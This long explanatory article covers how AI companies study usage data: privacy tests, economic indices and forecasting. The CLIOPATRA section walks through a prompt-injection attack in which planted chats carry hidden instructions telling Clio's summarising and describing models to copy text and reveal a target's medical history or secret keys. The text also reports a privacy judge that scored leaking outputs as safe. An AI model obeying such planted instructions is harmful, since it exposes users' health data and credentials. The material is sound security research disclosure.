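A Microsoft study, *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), involved a more intrusive intermediate step. A model read all of a user's sampled conversations and wrote a short profile with the person's employment or student status, field and level. Researchers then used the profile to help classify the conversations and kept only the classifications for the final analysis. Without the prompts in the appendix, a reader of the published totals would not know that the profiles had existed.

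### What the ChatGPT study found

By July 2025, about 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week and sending 18 billion messages a week. Messages unrelated to work grew faster than work messages, rising from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later, mainly because existing users changed their habits.

About 77% of conversations fell into three topics: practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice (roughly 29%), writing (about 24%) and seeking information (about 24%). Writing was the most common work use, at around 40% of work messages. In two-thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied. Only 4.2% of all messages concerned programming, far below the share in Anthropic's figures for Claude. The study didn't cover the API or coding agents, where much of the programming may have moved. Relationships and personal reflection made up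 1.9% of messages.

The researchers estimated gender from first names. Around 80% of active users had typically masculine names in the first months after launch, but 48% did by June 2025. Among users who gave their age, those aged 18 to 25 sent about 46% of the messages.

The clean room produced the results on education and occupation. According to *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), a blog post on the study, 37% of messages from users without a bachelor's degree were for work, compared with 46% for those with a bachelor's degree and 48% for those with further education. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts the highest share for an occupational group at 57%, among people in computing and mathematics. In management and business, 52% of work messages were about writing.

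What people did with ChatGPT varied surprisingly little between jobs. David Deming, who co-wrote the study, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the top category for educators was documenting and recording information, not teaching. This similarity makes it harder for a provider to guess a user's job, because a single request to summarise a document could come from almost any office.

### Three tests of anonymity

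Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their methods as protecting privacy, but the term has no fixed meaning. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, proposed a way to judge whether data is anonymous and therefore outside the GDPR. The draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) were open for comments until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). They revise three tests from 2014. McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* summarises them in plain terms, and the last column of this table applies them to Dana.

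| Test | Data passes if | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| No record isolation | It contains no unique combination of attributes that belongs to one person | A table of sessions has only one row for dental software, late emails and a Thursday evening |
| No linkage | Nobody can connect it to other data about the same person | The time in that row matches a change that Dana made to a public code project |
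| No inference | It supports no specific and meaningful conclusion about a person | The row also shows that its author rejected edits and gave up, so a recruiter who recognises Dana learns how she works |

Data is anonymous if it passes all three tests. If it fails one, it may still be anonymous, but its holder has to investigate further, in particular whether anyone could really use the failure to single a person out.

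Most detailed datasets fail the first test. OpenAI's five sets of labels allow about 144,000 combinations (2 × 24 × 3 × 333 × 3), so 1.1 million labelled messages would average fewer than eight per combination. Some combinations are very common, which leaves many others with a single message. OpenAI's internal rows would therefore probably fail, even with the message text removed. The published percentages would pass, because each is based on only one or two labels across a large group.

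Any useful statistic allows some inference, so the third test rules out only certain inferences. If a study found that most people who fix scheduling errors are professional developers, a reader could guess that Dana is one. The EDPB's approach is to imagine the same dataset without Dana's records. If the reader could still draw the conclusion, it comes from general knowledge about a population and doesn't count against the data. If the conclusion depends on Dana's own records and could affect her rights or interests, the data fails the test.

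The EDPB also says that whether data is anonymous can depend on who holds it. A cluster description may be anonymous for a member of the public but not for a provider that has kept the list of conversations behind it, and the provider would then still have to treat it as personal data. Making data anonymous is itself a use of personal data that needs a legal basis, so the GDPR applies when Clio processes a European user's session, even if the result is a harmless percentage.

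These three tests protect only individuals, so a statistic that revealed nothing about any person could pass them all and still expose an unannounced product at Dana's employer.

### CanaryBench and the danger of quotation

The simplest way for a cluster description to leak information is to copy something a user wrote. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026), who works at Adobe, measured this using canaries, which are unique strings, such as invented email addresses, that a tester plants and then looks for in the output. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations, put canaries in about 60% of them, and grouped the conversations into 54 clusters.

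Mehta's first system described each cluster by quoting example conversations. Canaries appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any (96%). Only 51 of the 1,835 canaries leaked (2.8%), because each description quoted only a few conversations. A description was therefore almost certain to expose someone in the cluster, even though the risk to each person was low.

Mehta then dropped clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and used software to delete text resembling an email address, telephone number, postcode or canary. This left 32 clusters, and no canary leaked. That is limited evidence of privacy, because the filter had patterns for the strings Mehta had planted. Such patterns would miss an identifying description that a real user might write, such as "the only vet in our village".

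CanaryBench's result should concern any company that illustrates its usage reports with real quotations. The paper didn't test Clio, whose models write descriptions in their own words from summaries that should already omit names.

### CLIOPATRA

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked Clio's design in *CLIOPATRA*, first published in March 2026. They ran the attack on a local copy of the system, not on Anthropic's servers. The attacker already knows a particular person's age, gender and at least one symptom, and wants to learn which disease that person discussed with the chatbot.

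The attack exploits the minimum cluster size, which normally protects users:

1. The attacker writes a chat that mentions the known age, gender and symptom, so that Clio will place it close to the target's chat.
2. The chat also contains hidden instructions. One tells the model that summarises conversations to copy the text unchanged. Another tells the model that describes clusters to include the medical history it finds there.
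3. If the minimum size is 50, the attacker submits 49 copies, from several accounts if necessary.
4. If the target's chat joins them, the cluster reaches 50 and survives. The attacker looks for the known details in the published descriptions and reads off the disease.

If an attacker wrote 49 of the 50 chats a cluster needs to appear, those chats do not conceal the target's. The threshold instead helps the attacker detect the target's chat, because the cluster appears only if that chat is in it.

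Annamalai and colleagues mixed each of 100 invented medical chats into 1,000 real ones from WildChat. They ran the pipeline with four families of models and assumed that the attacker knew one symptom and a list of 47 possible diseases. A language model that guessed from the known facts, without Clio's output, was right 22% of the time.

| Models running the pipeline | Planted chats joined the target's | Attacker named the right disease | Attacker read the disease directly and was sure of it |
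|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 89% | 81% | 65% |
| Gemma | 46% | 44% | 19% |
| Llama | 52% | 42% | 20% |
| Claude | 43% | 39% | 17% |

The third column includes lucky guesses, because the attacker guessed whenever the descriptions revealed nothing useful. The last column is a better measure of what Clio leaked, because it covers only the cases in which the attacker found the target's cluster and a disease in its description. In those cases, the attacker was right every time for three of the model families and 98% of the time for Qwen. For Claude, the family that Clio's prompts were written for, the leak affected about one target in six.

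The automated privacy check made no difference. In a separate test, Annamalai and colleagues gave it 163 descriptions from which they had already extracted a disease. It flagged none of them and gave more than half a perfect score of 5. Its output justified the scores by the absence of names and places and the generic ages and symptoms. This was consistent with its scoring guide, which barely covers attackers who already know some of the facts.

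A stealthier version disguised the result as a harmless request to write about a link between Covid-19 and the disease. With Claude models, it worked about as often as the undisguised version, though about 15% of the descriptions still contained an age, gender or symptom. Annamalai and colleagues argue that the disguised descriptions would look innocent to human reviewers, but they didn't test this with any reviewers.

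Larger samples gave much better protection. When the attacker knew five symptoms and the pipeline used Claude models, sure answers fell from 26% of targets among 1,000 chats to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. There were 100 targets, so the last figure represents two people. That is enough to show that a large sample doesn't make the attack impossible, but too few to estimate the risk reliably.

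In an experiment directly relevant to coding agents, Annamalai and colleagues wrote 100 requests to build and publish an app, each with a company's name and a secret access key. An attacker who knew the company and the type of app recovered the key in 56% of cases. The attack failed in the rest, where the summary had left out the key. The requests included an instruction to keep the name and key exactly as written. This made the key easier to recover, possibly because it led the summarising model to copy both.

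Annamalai and colleagues believe that similar systems at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have the same weakness, but they didn't test any of them. OpenAI's fixed labels would block the most direct attack because they can't contain a hidden message. Planted accounts could still help a small group reach the 100-user minimum. The attack was much less reliable against Urania, a research system with formal privacy guarantees.

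### The 2026 pilot and the Imperial College audit

Five months after CLIOPATRA appeared, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had let three outside groups design studies with the tool. They were Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, the University of Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions, which Anthropic ran on about 250,000 conversations per group from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai chats, and METR studied Claude Code sessions from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

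The Stanford group found that over half of conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. METR's early results suggest that newer models save developers more time than older ones. Oxford's early results link people's moods to Claude's behaviour. For example, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm.

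No outside researcher saw a conversation or ran the tool. The outside groups tested their questions on WildChat, and Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final versions. Anthropic staff then read every cluster description before sharing it, and altered or removed fewer than 5% of the clusters in each study. Anthropic could check the write-ups for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and advice on breaking its rules, but had no right to block unwelcome findings.

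This arrangement protects users but makes mistakes harder to catch. Some questions that worked on WildChat gave misleading categories on real Claude traffic, which is less casual. Nobody could read the conversations to find out why. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the question's poor wording had distorted them.

Before publishing the data, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London the clusters and $1,000 in Claude credits. It asked them to identify users or cause any of the harms in its threat model, a document that lists the attackers and harms a system should withstand. The specialists had not identified anyone after two weeks.

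They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence, because the cluster's description repeated distinctive wording from the project's tools. Anthropic didn't count this as a violation, since it revealed no person or organisation. Anthropic thinks a company's private tool is very unlikely to show up this way, because many unrelated users would have to use it and the studies excluded business customers. It still plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially and change how its models write descriptions.

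That single link may be the audit's most informative result for agent users, because distinctive text from a tool survived the summary, the description and the human review. If the text had come from an internal tool at Dana's company, the cluster could have exposed her employer.

### Who the audit's attacker is

In its threat model, Anthropic assumes a skilled outsider who works only from published material. This attacker has the released clusters, knows how the tool works, and can search the web, public records and social media with the best available AI models. Anthropic based this attacker on the UK privacy regulator's "motivated intruder" and adopted the EDPB's three tests as its standard for released data.

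The document lists four harms. The attacker might link a named person to their use of Claude, learn a sensitive fact about someone, learn one about a small group (such as a single religious congregation), or link an organisation to a secret activity (such as an unannounced product). By including organisations, Anthropic goes further than the EDPB, whose tests cover only people.

An attack can succeed without identifying anyone by name, for example by narrowing a cluster to twenty real people. Anthropic considers this worse for a cluster about ending a relationship than for one about swimming. Readers can sometimes work out a number that Anthropic has hidden. If 70 of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium, the last one must show high. Anthropic treats this as a problem only if it leads to one of the four harms.

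### Are planted chats a realistic threat?

Anthropic's threat model includes an attacker who plants conversations, but Anthropic dismisses the attack as impractical. It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so the attacker wouldn't know when to plant chats or which question the researchers would ask. The chats would then have to be randomly sampled from a very large volume of traffic, group together tightly enough, and get past automated and human checks. Anthropic calls the attack possible but "far out of proportion to the reward".

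Random sampling is the strongest of these arguments, and CLIOPATRA largely leaves it unaddressed because it places the target's chat in the dataset from the start. Suppose people held 500 million conversations during the study period (an invented figure) and Anthropic sampled 250,000 of them. Each conversation would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of selection, so the attacker would need to submit about 98,000 planted chats to get 49 into the sample.

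That number would deter a nosy acquaintance but not a group as well organised as the laboratories that Anthropic accused of copying Claude. Annamalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's September report on such abuse in reply. However, planting more chats doesn't make the target's chat more likely to be sampled. If that chat has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being sampled and the attack then works 2% of the time, the overall chance of success is about 1 in 100,000. Someone who discussed the same illness in twenty conversations would face roughly twenty times that risk, which is still small.

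Anthropic's argument about secrecy is weaker now that outsiders design studies. A researcher may know the question in advance, and perhaps the dates, and could plant chats or tell someone who would. The threat model covers malicious researchers and people who plant chats separately, and Annamalai and colleagues object that it omits the combination. The Imperial team couldn't have tested the combination either, because it received finished clusters. Anthropic could remove most of this risk by always sampling from a period that ended before the researchers knew about the study.

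It is hard to assess how well human review works. A reviewer would probably notice a description that gave one person's age, gender and disease, but might miss a disguised one among hundreds of ordinary clusters.

The comparison of effort with reward also fits poorly with the EDPB's draft. Slaughter and May's *Anonymous to whom?* notes that the EDPB warns organisations not to rely on an attacker's "lack of motivation", because motives are hard to prove and can change. Cost and time do count, so Anthropic can rely on the difficulty of planting 98,000 chats, but not on the assumption that nobody would want to plant them.

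Attackers may also gain more from agent sessions than from medical chats, because a working access key is valuable whoever owns it, while a diagnosis is useful only if the attacker knows whose it is. An attacker might therefore try to collect secrets from anyone in the sample, which would avoid the 1 in 2,000 problem. Annamalai and colleagues leave untargeted attacks to future work, so nobody has shown that this would succeed. For now, CLIOPATRA is good evidence that Clio's layers of protection can all fail at once, but it provides little evidence that any particular user of Claude is in danger.

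### Tracing clusters from the inside

The threat model covers only the data Anthropic releases to outside researchers. It excludes the company's general handling of user data, its internal use of the tool and the security of its servers. The audit therefore couldn't show whether an employee, an intruder or a court with access to the underlying records could trace a cluster back to Dana.

Anthropic can deliberately trace some results back to users. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* states that staff have no access to raw conversations when they use the tool for research, but that results from a separate version for safety work "can be linked back to individual accounts". According to Tamkin and colleagues, the safety version leaves out the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy check because its purpose is to find people who break the rules. Only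 a small number of authorised staff can see the results. Anthropic also runs this version on some API traffic, which it excluded from the published research.

In one case, Clio found a cluster of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff traced the cluster to the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated, and removed them.

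## What usage statistics reveal about markets and economies

Most figures that providers publish describe large groups, such as an occupation, a country or the whole market for AI models. Random errors largely cancel out across millions of sessions, so these figures can be very precise, but they can still be misleading because a provider's customers are rarely typical of the economy. Anthropic has used its records to study when people work, which tasks take the most computation and how far agents have spread beyond software. OpenRouter, Microsoft and Perplexity have studied usage from other positions in the market. It is unclear whether any of this data can predict official statistics.

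### The working week in the Anthropic Economic Index

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. Earlier editions each used a single week of conversations. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic sampled traffic every day, which let it track usage hour by hour. The sample covers Claude's chat product, Cowork (an agent for general office work), Claude Code, and API requests sent directly to Anthropic. Classifiers label each sampled conversation by its purpose, its output and the kind of job it belongs to.

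Personal use rises from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, with the largest shift in high-income countries. Conversations about job applications fall at weekends, while questions about starting a business peak. In Claude Code, people work less on data storage and the internal structure of software at weekends, and more on games, automated trading and their own agents.

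People ask Claude for the news at 7 a.m. and for sleep advice at around 5 a.m. Recipe requests are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. When people use Claude for work at night or at weekends, their tasks tend to come from better-paid occupations. Anthropic suggests that marketing managers and programmers may work outside office hours more often than clerical staff, though it can't confirm which jobs these users have.

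Tax conversations gave the sharpest signal. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, they were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They were about as common on 15 April, then fell steeply the next day. Comparing with May probably makes the spike look larger, since most Americans have filed by then.

Economists would expect these patterns, so their main value is as a check on the method. If tax questions peak around tax day and recipe requests peak at dinner time, Anthropic has some reason to trust the data about unscheduled events too.

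### Computation and wages

Anthropic also found that better-paid work tends to use more computation. It matched each work conversation in chat and Cowork to the occupation whose workers typically do that task, then compared each conversation's token count with the occupation's median wage. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors ($80 an hour against $37), and conversations about their tasks use about 2.5 times as many tokens.

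When Anthropic divided conversations into three groups by wage, a typical conversation in the top group used 2.07 times as many tokens as one in the bottom group. Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn and users took 1.53 times as many turns, which together explain roughly all of the difference. Because the workers also contribute more, Anthropic concludes that Claude looks more like it is assisting well-paid workers than replacing them. The type of output explains about 44% of the relationship between wages and tokens. Conversations about building an app use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many as the median.

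This analysis assigns wages by task, not by person, so if a surgeon asks Claude to tidy up a clinic's accounts, the conversation counts as bookkeeping. The link between wages and token use also has large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks use only about a twentieth as many tokens. Token counts might therefore help a provider estimate the value of work across a large group of accounts, even without seeing the content, but they would be a poor guide to the value of work in any one account.

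### Survey answers linked to sessions

Usage records contain little about what people expect from AI. In April 2026, Anthropic began surveying a random sample of Claude users and linking their answers to their sessions. It used up to 20 sessions per person from mid-May to early June and dropped anyone with fewer than five, which left about 9,700 people.

Nearly six in ten respondents expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work in a year's time. More than a third expected it to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks. One in ten thought they were likely or very likely to lose their job within the year. That is slightly below the actual rate of job loss in the US, but most respondents have office jobs, which are probably safer than average.

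By linking these expectations to sessions, Anthropic found that people who handed whole tasks to Claude were more optimistic about their pay, job security and chances of finding another job. Anthropic can't rule out that enthusiasts simply delegate more, although the result barely changed after adjusting for how long people had used Claude.

The share of their tasks that survey respondents said AI can already do was about 10 percentage points lower in high-income countries than elsewhere. The share of sessions in which users handed over a whole task was 7.3 percentage points lower for women than for men in similar occupations, though women made up only 12% of the linked sample.

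An analyst who inferred users' jobs from sessions alone would badly underestimate how many managers use Claude. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but only 4% of sessions involved management tasks. Anthropic thinks managers use Claude mostly for other things, which is plausible because few people use a chatbot for tasks such as running a team meeting.

Linked surveys can also cover more personal subjects. In December 2026, Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* related the wellbeing of about 2,000 Claude users to their use of AI. Wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how people approached AI than to how much they used Claude.

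### What agents do, counted by tool call

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of agents based on 998,481 tool calls from its public API and on sessions from Claude Code. The API carries traffic from thousands of customers' agents, but Anthropic can't reliably group their requests into sessions, so it analysed each tool call separately. Claude read each call with the customer's instructions and the conversation so far, and judged what field the work was in, how risky the action was and whether a person was involved. Anthropic's researchers could not inspect the underlying data themselves.

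Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, while customer service, sales, finance, e-commerce and several other fields each made up at most a few percent. About 73% of calls seemed to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic treats this figure as an upper limit because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, seemed irreversible.

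Software engineering's share of agent activity may be larger than its share of tasks, because the study counted tool calls. Suppose a coding agent makes 100 calls to finish a task and a customer service agent makes five. If businesses ran twenty customer service tasks for every coding task, each field would produce half of the calls, but software would account for less than 5% of the tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample over-represents work with many steps. The study is good evidence of where agents are most active, but weaker evidence of how many businesses use them for each purpose.

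Anthropic also can't see what happens outside the API. Claude scored some calls as financial trades and others as attempts to steal data, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades took place and believes many of the theft attempts were security tests.

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, so it could study trends in how people supervise agents. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. New users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A provider can see from these figures how far its customers trust the product, while a competitor without such logs could learn this only by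 asking them.

### How researchers use Claude

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that 128,914 of them came from chat and Cowork and 78,135 from Claude Code. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), all the sessions took place on consumer plans between 2 August and 30 September. The data would therefore not include a pharmaceutical company's sessions under a business contract.

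Anthropic compared the sessions with its own estimates of how researchers spend their time.

| Activity | Researchers' time | Chat and Cowork sessions | Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Anthropic also surveyed 528 scientists, mostly active AI users in the life and health sciences. They ranked ideas and hypotheses as the most important activity for their results, followed by data gathering. These were therefore the two activities for which researchers used Claude least relative to the time they spend on them. They used it most for tasks that AI already does well. In chat and Cowork, tasks in the top fifth of Anthropic's capability ratings appeared about twice as often as the time researchers spend on them would suggest, and in Claude Code they appeared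 four times as often.

EconoTimes relays several possible reasons for the gap: gathering data often means physical work, some scientists prefer to think up their own ideas, and people may develop hypotheses during sessions that the classifier labels as something else. In that last case, part of the gap would be measurement error. The share of sessions devoted to ideas and hypotheses also varies by product. In a separate sample from Claude Science, a research product Anthropic released in beta in June, it was 8%, nearly twice the share in chat and Cowork.

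### Other positions in the market

When a customer moves requests from Anthropic's models to another company's, Anthropic can't see where they go. OpenRouter, which sells access to models from dozens of developers through one API, can see such moves when they happen on its platform.

OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens and 209 billion requests between December 2025 and November 2026. To find out how much of this came from agents, OpenRouter gave each access key a score from 0 to 1, based on seven signals. The four it names are the rate of tool calls, the time between requests, the number of turns per request and the number of tools supplied. It classed keys scoring at least 0.5 as agents and keys below 0.25 as people. None of the named signals requires reading a prompt, so OpenRouter classified usage across a large part of the market mostly or entirely from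 metadata.

In October, OpenRouter keys classed as agents used a tool in 80% of requests, compared with 1% for people, and the median gap between their requests was 8.5 seconds, compared with 47 for people. By November, agents' share of traffic depended heavily on the measure. They sent 79% of tokens and accounted for 54% of spending, but made only 21% of requests. The measure also mattered for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They handled 73% of tokens in the second week of November, but closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending.

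Databricks, a data software company, runs a gateway through which thousands of businesses send requests to AI models. It publishes each AI company's share of tokens and spending. It calculates spending at list prices, so a customer with a large discount would seem to spend more than it does.

Microsoft's studies are closer to Anthropic's in method. *Working with AI* (2025) examined about 100,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from January to September 2024, with private details removed. According to *Where can AI be used?* (2026), Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4o to match each conversation to a work activity in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. A second set of 100,000 contained only conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down. Microsoft used this set only to judge how well Copilot did, because people who leave ratings may not be typical.

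Perplexity studied its Comet browser, which includes an agent that acts on websites. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang et al., 2025) found that productivity and learning made up 57% of requests to the agent, and that more than half of requests were for personal use. Usage of Anthropic's API differs sharply, mostly because the products differ. People use a browser to shop and take courses, while Anthropic's API customers are mainly businesses and developers.

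The table shows how much access to content each study required.

| Study | Sample | Use of content |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Economic Index, June 2026 | Daily samples from chat, Cowork, Claude Code and the API | Classifiers read conversations |
| Anthropic, agent autonomy | 998,481 API tool calls, plus Claude Code sessions | Claude read each call in context |
| Anthropic, researchers | About 207,000 consumer sessions | Needed to sort sessions by research task |
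| OpenRouter | 209 billion requests | Not needed for the signals it names |
| Databricks | Traffic from thousands of companies | Not needed to count tokens and prices |
| *Working with AI* | About 100,000 US conversations | GPT-4o read edited conversations |
| *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* | 686,722 conversations by 54,841 Copilot users | A model read them and profiled each user |
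| Perplexity | Hundreds of millions of interactions | Needed to sort requests by topic |

A provider can learn the size of the market, its prices and the spread of agents without reading anyone's text. To learn what the work is about, it needs either the text or a proxy for it, such as the name of a connector.

### Sampling error and bias

With samples this large, random error is tiny. If a provider draws *n* independent sessions and a share *p* of them concerns some topic, the standard error of that share is:

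√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a 2% share estimated from a random sample of a million sessions, the standard error is 0.014 percentage points. In 95 out of 100 such samples, the estimate would fall within about 0.03 points of the true share in the provider's traffic.

Real sessions aren't fully independent, because one customer's sessions resemble each other. If each customer supplied 100 sessions with a correlation of 0.5 between them, the variance would be about 50 times as large, but the standard error would still be small, at 0.10 points.

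Classifier errors can matter much more. Suppose the classifier finds 90% of the sessions on the topic and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The provider would estimate the topic's share at 2.8% instead of 2%, an error more than fifty times the original standard error. A larger sample would not reduce this error. To correct the figure, as in the healthcare example, the provider would have to measure the classifier's error rates on conversations that people are allowed to read.

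The mix of customers can distort results even more. In the Economic Index survey, about 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers. Anthropic could remove part of this distortion by weighting each occupation by its share of the US workforce. However, weighting wouldn't correct for differences between lawyers who use Claude and lawyers who don't, because a provider has no sessions from the second group.

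Differences between providers suggest how large these effects are. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026. In OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, only 4.2% of messages concerned programming. The two companies attract different users and counted different things. Anthropic's category is broader than programming, and its figure counts conversations, while OpenAI's counts messages. Sampling error explains almost none of the gap.

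Even an accurate label can be too broad to reveal much. *Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* applied OpenAI's category "Seeking Information" to chats donated by volunteers, and reports that it includes questions about symptoms, celebrities and the law. A rise in that category could mean that more people were worried about their health or that more were following celebrity news.

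Changes over time are also hard to interpret because the users change too. Anthropic points out that the number of people using Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February 2026. If the share of sessions on debugging fell during those weeks, existing users might have changed their habits, or new users might have brought different work. The provider can separate the two by following the same accounts over time, which isn't possible from the published totals.

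### Could usage data predict official figures?

Governments publish most economic statistics weeks or months after the period they describe, while a provider could see related activity the same day. A rise in requests for help with job applications, together with a fall in requests to write job adverts, might be an early sign of a weaker labour market. Requests for holiday itineraries could hint at demand for travel.

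Product adoption would probably be the easiest to measure. A provider could count the suppliers named in coding sessions across thousands of companies before those suppliers published their quarterly results. OpenRouter already has early data like this for AI models. It noticed that from early October 2026 spending stopped keeping pace with token use, possibly because businesses had begun to watch their costs. An investor without such data would have to wait for the AI companies' own figures.

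Economists have tested a similar idea with internet searches. In *Predicting the Present with Google Trends* (2012), Hyunyoung Choi and Hal Varian, both then at Google, estimated figures such as car sales and unemployment claims before their official release. In simplified form, their model for monthly sales was:

sales this month = *a* × sales last month + *b* × sales in the same month last year + *c* × searches this month

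The model that included the searches typically had 5% to 20% less error than one that left them out. Car sales in June usually resemble those in May and those of the previous June, so a provider that shows only that its usage rises and falls with sales hasn't shown that its data improves a forecast based on past sales.

Google Flu Trends is the best-known failure of the same idea. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate doctor visits for flu-like illness from people's searches, about two weeks ahead of official reports. It matched the official figures well at first, but underestimated the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) found that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point they were more than double the official rate. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

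Lazer and colleagues blamed two main problems. Google had chosen its search terms from about 50 million candidates by how well they fitted just 1,152 data points, so some terms probably matched flu only because both peak in winter. Google also kept changing its search engine, for instance by suggesting related health searches, which changed what people typed even when their health was the same.

Both problems are worse in AI usage data. A provider can extract thousands of labels from its sessions, and some will match any economic series by chance. The products also change faster than Google's search page did. Nearly half of the tokens in OpenRouter's year of data came in the last eight full weeks. A model fitted to spring data would have had to predict the autumn from traffic that was very different in size and composition.

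The usage data also covers a short period. Choi and Varian's model needs a figure for the same month of the previous year. Anthropic switched to continuous sampling only for its June 2026 report, so it will need some time before it can tell a seasonal pattern in that data from a new trend.

Neither the June Economic Index nor the February study of agents tests whether usage predicted a later official figure. The tax spike shows that Claude usage responds to economic events, which is necessary for a forecast but far from sufficient. Anthropic expects that Claude's economic impact will eventually show up in employment and productivity figures as much as in usage logs.

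Providers already have the data for better tests. OpenAI has matched usage at listed companies to their financial results, so it could check whether a change in a company's usage comes before a change in its sales. Anthropic could check whether the occupations in which respondents most feared losing their jobs went on to lose more jobs. For a convincing test, the provider would record its forecast before the official figure came out, then compare its accuracy with that of a simple forecast based on past values. If the forecast from usage data was more accurate, the provider would have an advantage over everyone who had to wait for the official release.

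### Who decides what outsiders see

Outsiders can't check most of these results, because providers choose what to study and what to publish. In Guo's MIT Technology Review article *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Anka Reuel says of the companies' reports, "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel is one of the leaders of the AI Observatory, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share. Researchers from MIT, Stanford, the Data Provenance Initiative and other institutions created it in 2026 in response to this problem.

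The Observatory combines seven existing datasets, with 24,521 conversations between 5,000 users and 52 models. At that size, the standard error for a 2% share would be about 0.09 percentage points, which is precise enough for most purposes. Its weakness is bias, since people who donate their conversations may leave out embarrassing ones or otherwise differ from other users. The conversations also date from 2023 to 2025, before agents overtook people on OpenRouter in early 2026. The Observatory can therefore help check what companies reported about chatbots in those years, but not what they now report about agents.

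Some critics suspect that companies leave out topics that would embarrass them. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that recent reports by OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention erotic content, although plenty of other evidence shows that people use chatbots for it. The paper acknowledges that the companies may have included it in a broader category. That would be less serious than deleting it, but readers still couldn't tell how common such conversations are.

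Companies also exclude many conversations before analysis. OpenAI's 2025 study left out minors and people who had opted out of model training. According to The Decoder, it also left out business, education and API customers, people who weren't logged in, and deleted and banned accounts. Several of these exclusions protect users or respect their choices, and including those groups would have drawn criticism too, but the exclusions still affect the results. A study without minors can't show how much schoolchildren use ChatGPT for homework, and one without banned accounts will underestimate misuse.

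Anthropic accepts part of the criticism. When it announced its pilot with outside researchers, it wrote that companies' analyses "often answer the lab's questions" and that public datasets lean towards casual use and may not represent most people. It presented the pilot as an attempt to solve both problems.

Anthropic kept some control over the pilot's data. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), which analyses 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from the pilot, reports that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations because they broke its usage policies. Anthropic, however, says it shared most of the categories that involved misuse and withheld or altered only those that described how users got around its safeguards. The difference matters to anyone measuring misuse, because removing conversations that broke the policies would remove the ones they need to count.

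Microsoft says it hasn't released the conversations behind *Working with AI* because of privacy and legal obligations, though it has published the resulting figures for each occupation and work activity. In *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?*, the non-profit research institute Ai2 describes releasing the full text of more than 250,000 queries to its own tools for scientists, along with records of what users clicked. Other researchers can use this data to check Ai2's categories, which they can't do with Anthropic's study of scientists. But full text also allows the kind of inference that Zaman and Garimella made from edited chat histories, and a scientist's queries may reveal an unpublished idea.

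Marsh (2026), in *We Need Google Trends for AI*, proposes a public tool that would show how often people ask AI about different subjects, in enough detail to follow trends without exposing individuals. Marsh wants it mainly for research on risks. Researchers can already test whether a chatbot gives harmful answers to a question, but they can't tell how many people ask it. The tool would also give economists and investors some of the early information that only providers have now. Its operators would have to decide the smallest group it could show, and repeated searches might reveal more than any single chart.

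## Differential privacy and the inferences it still allows

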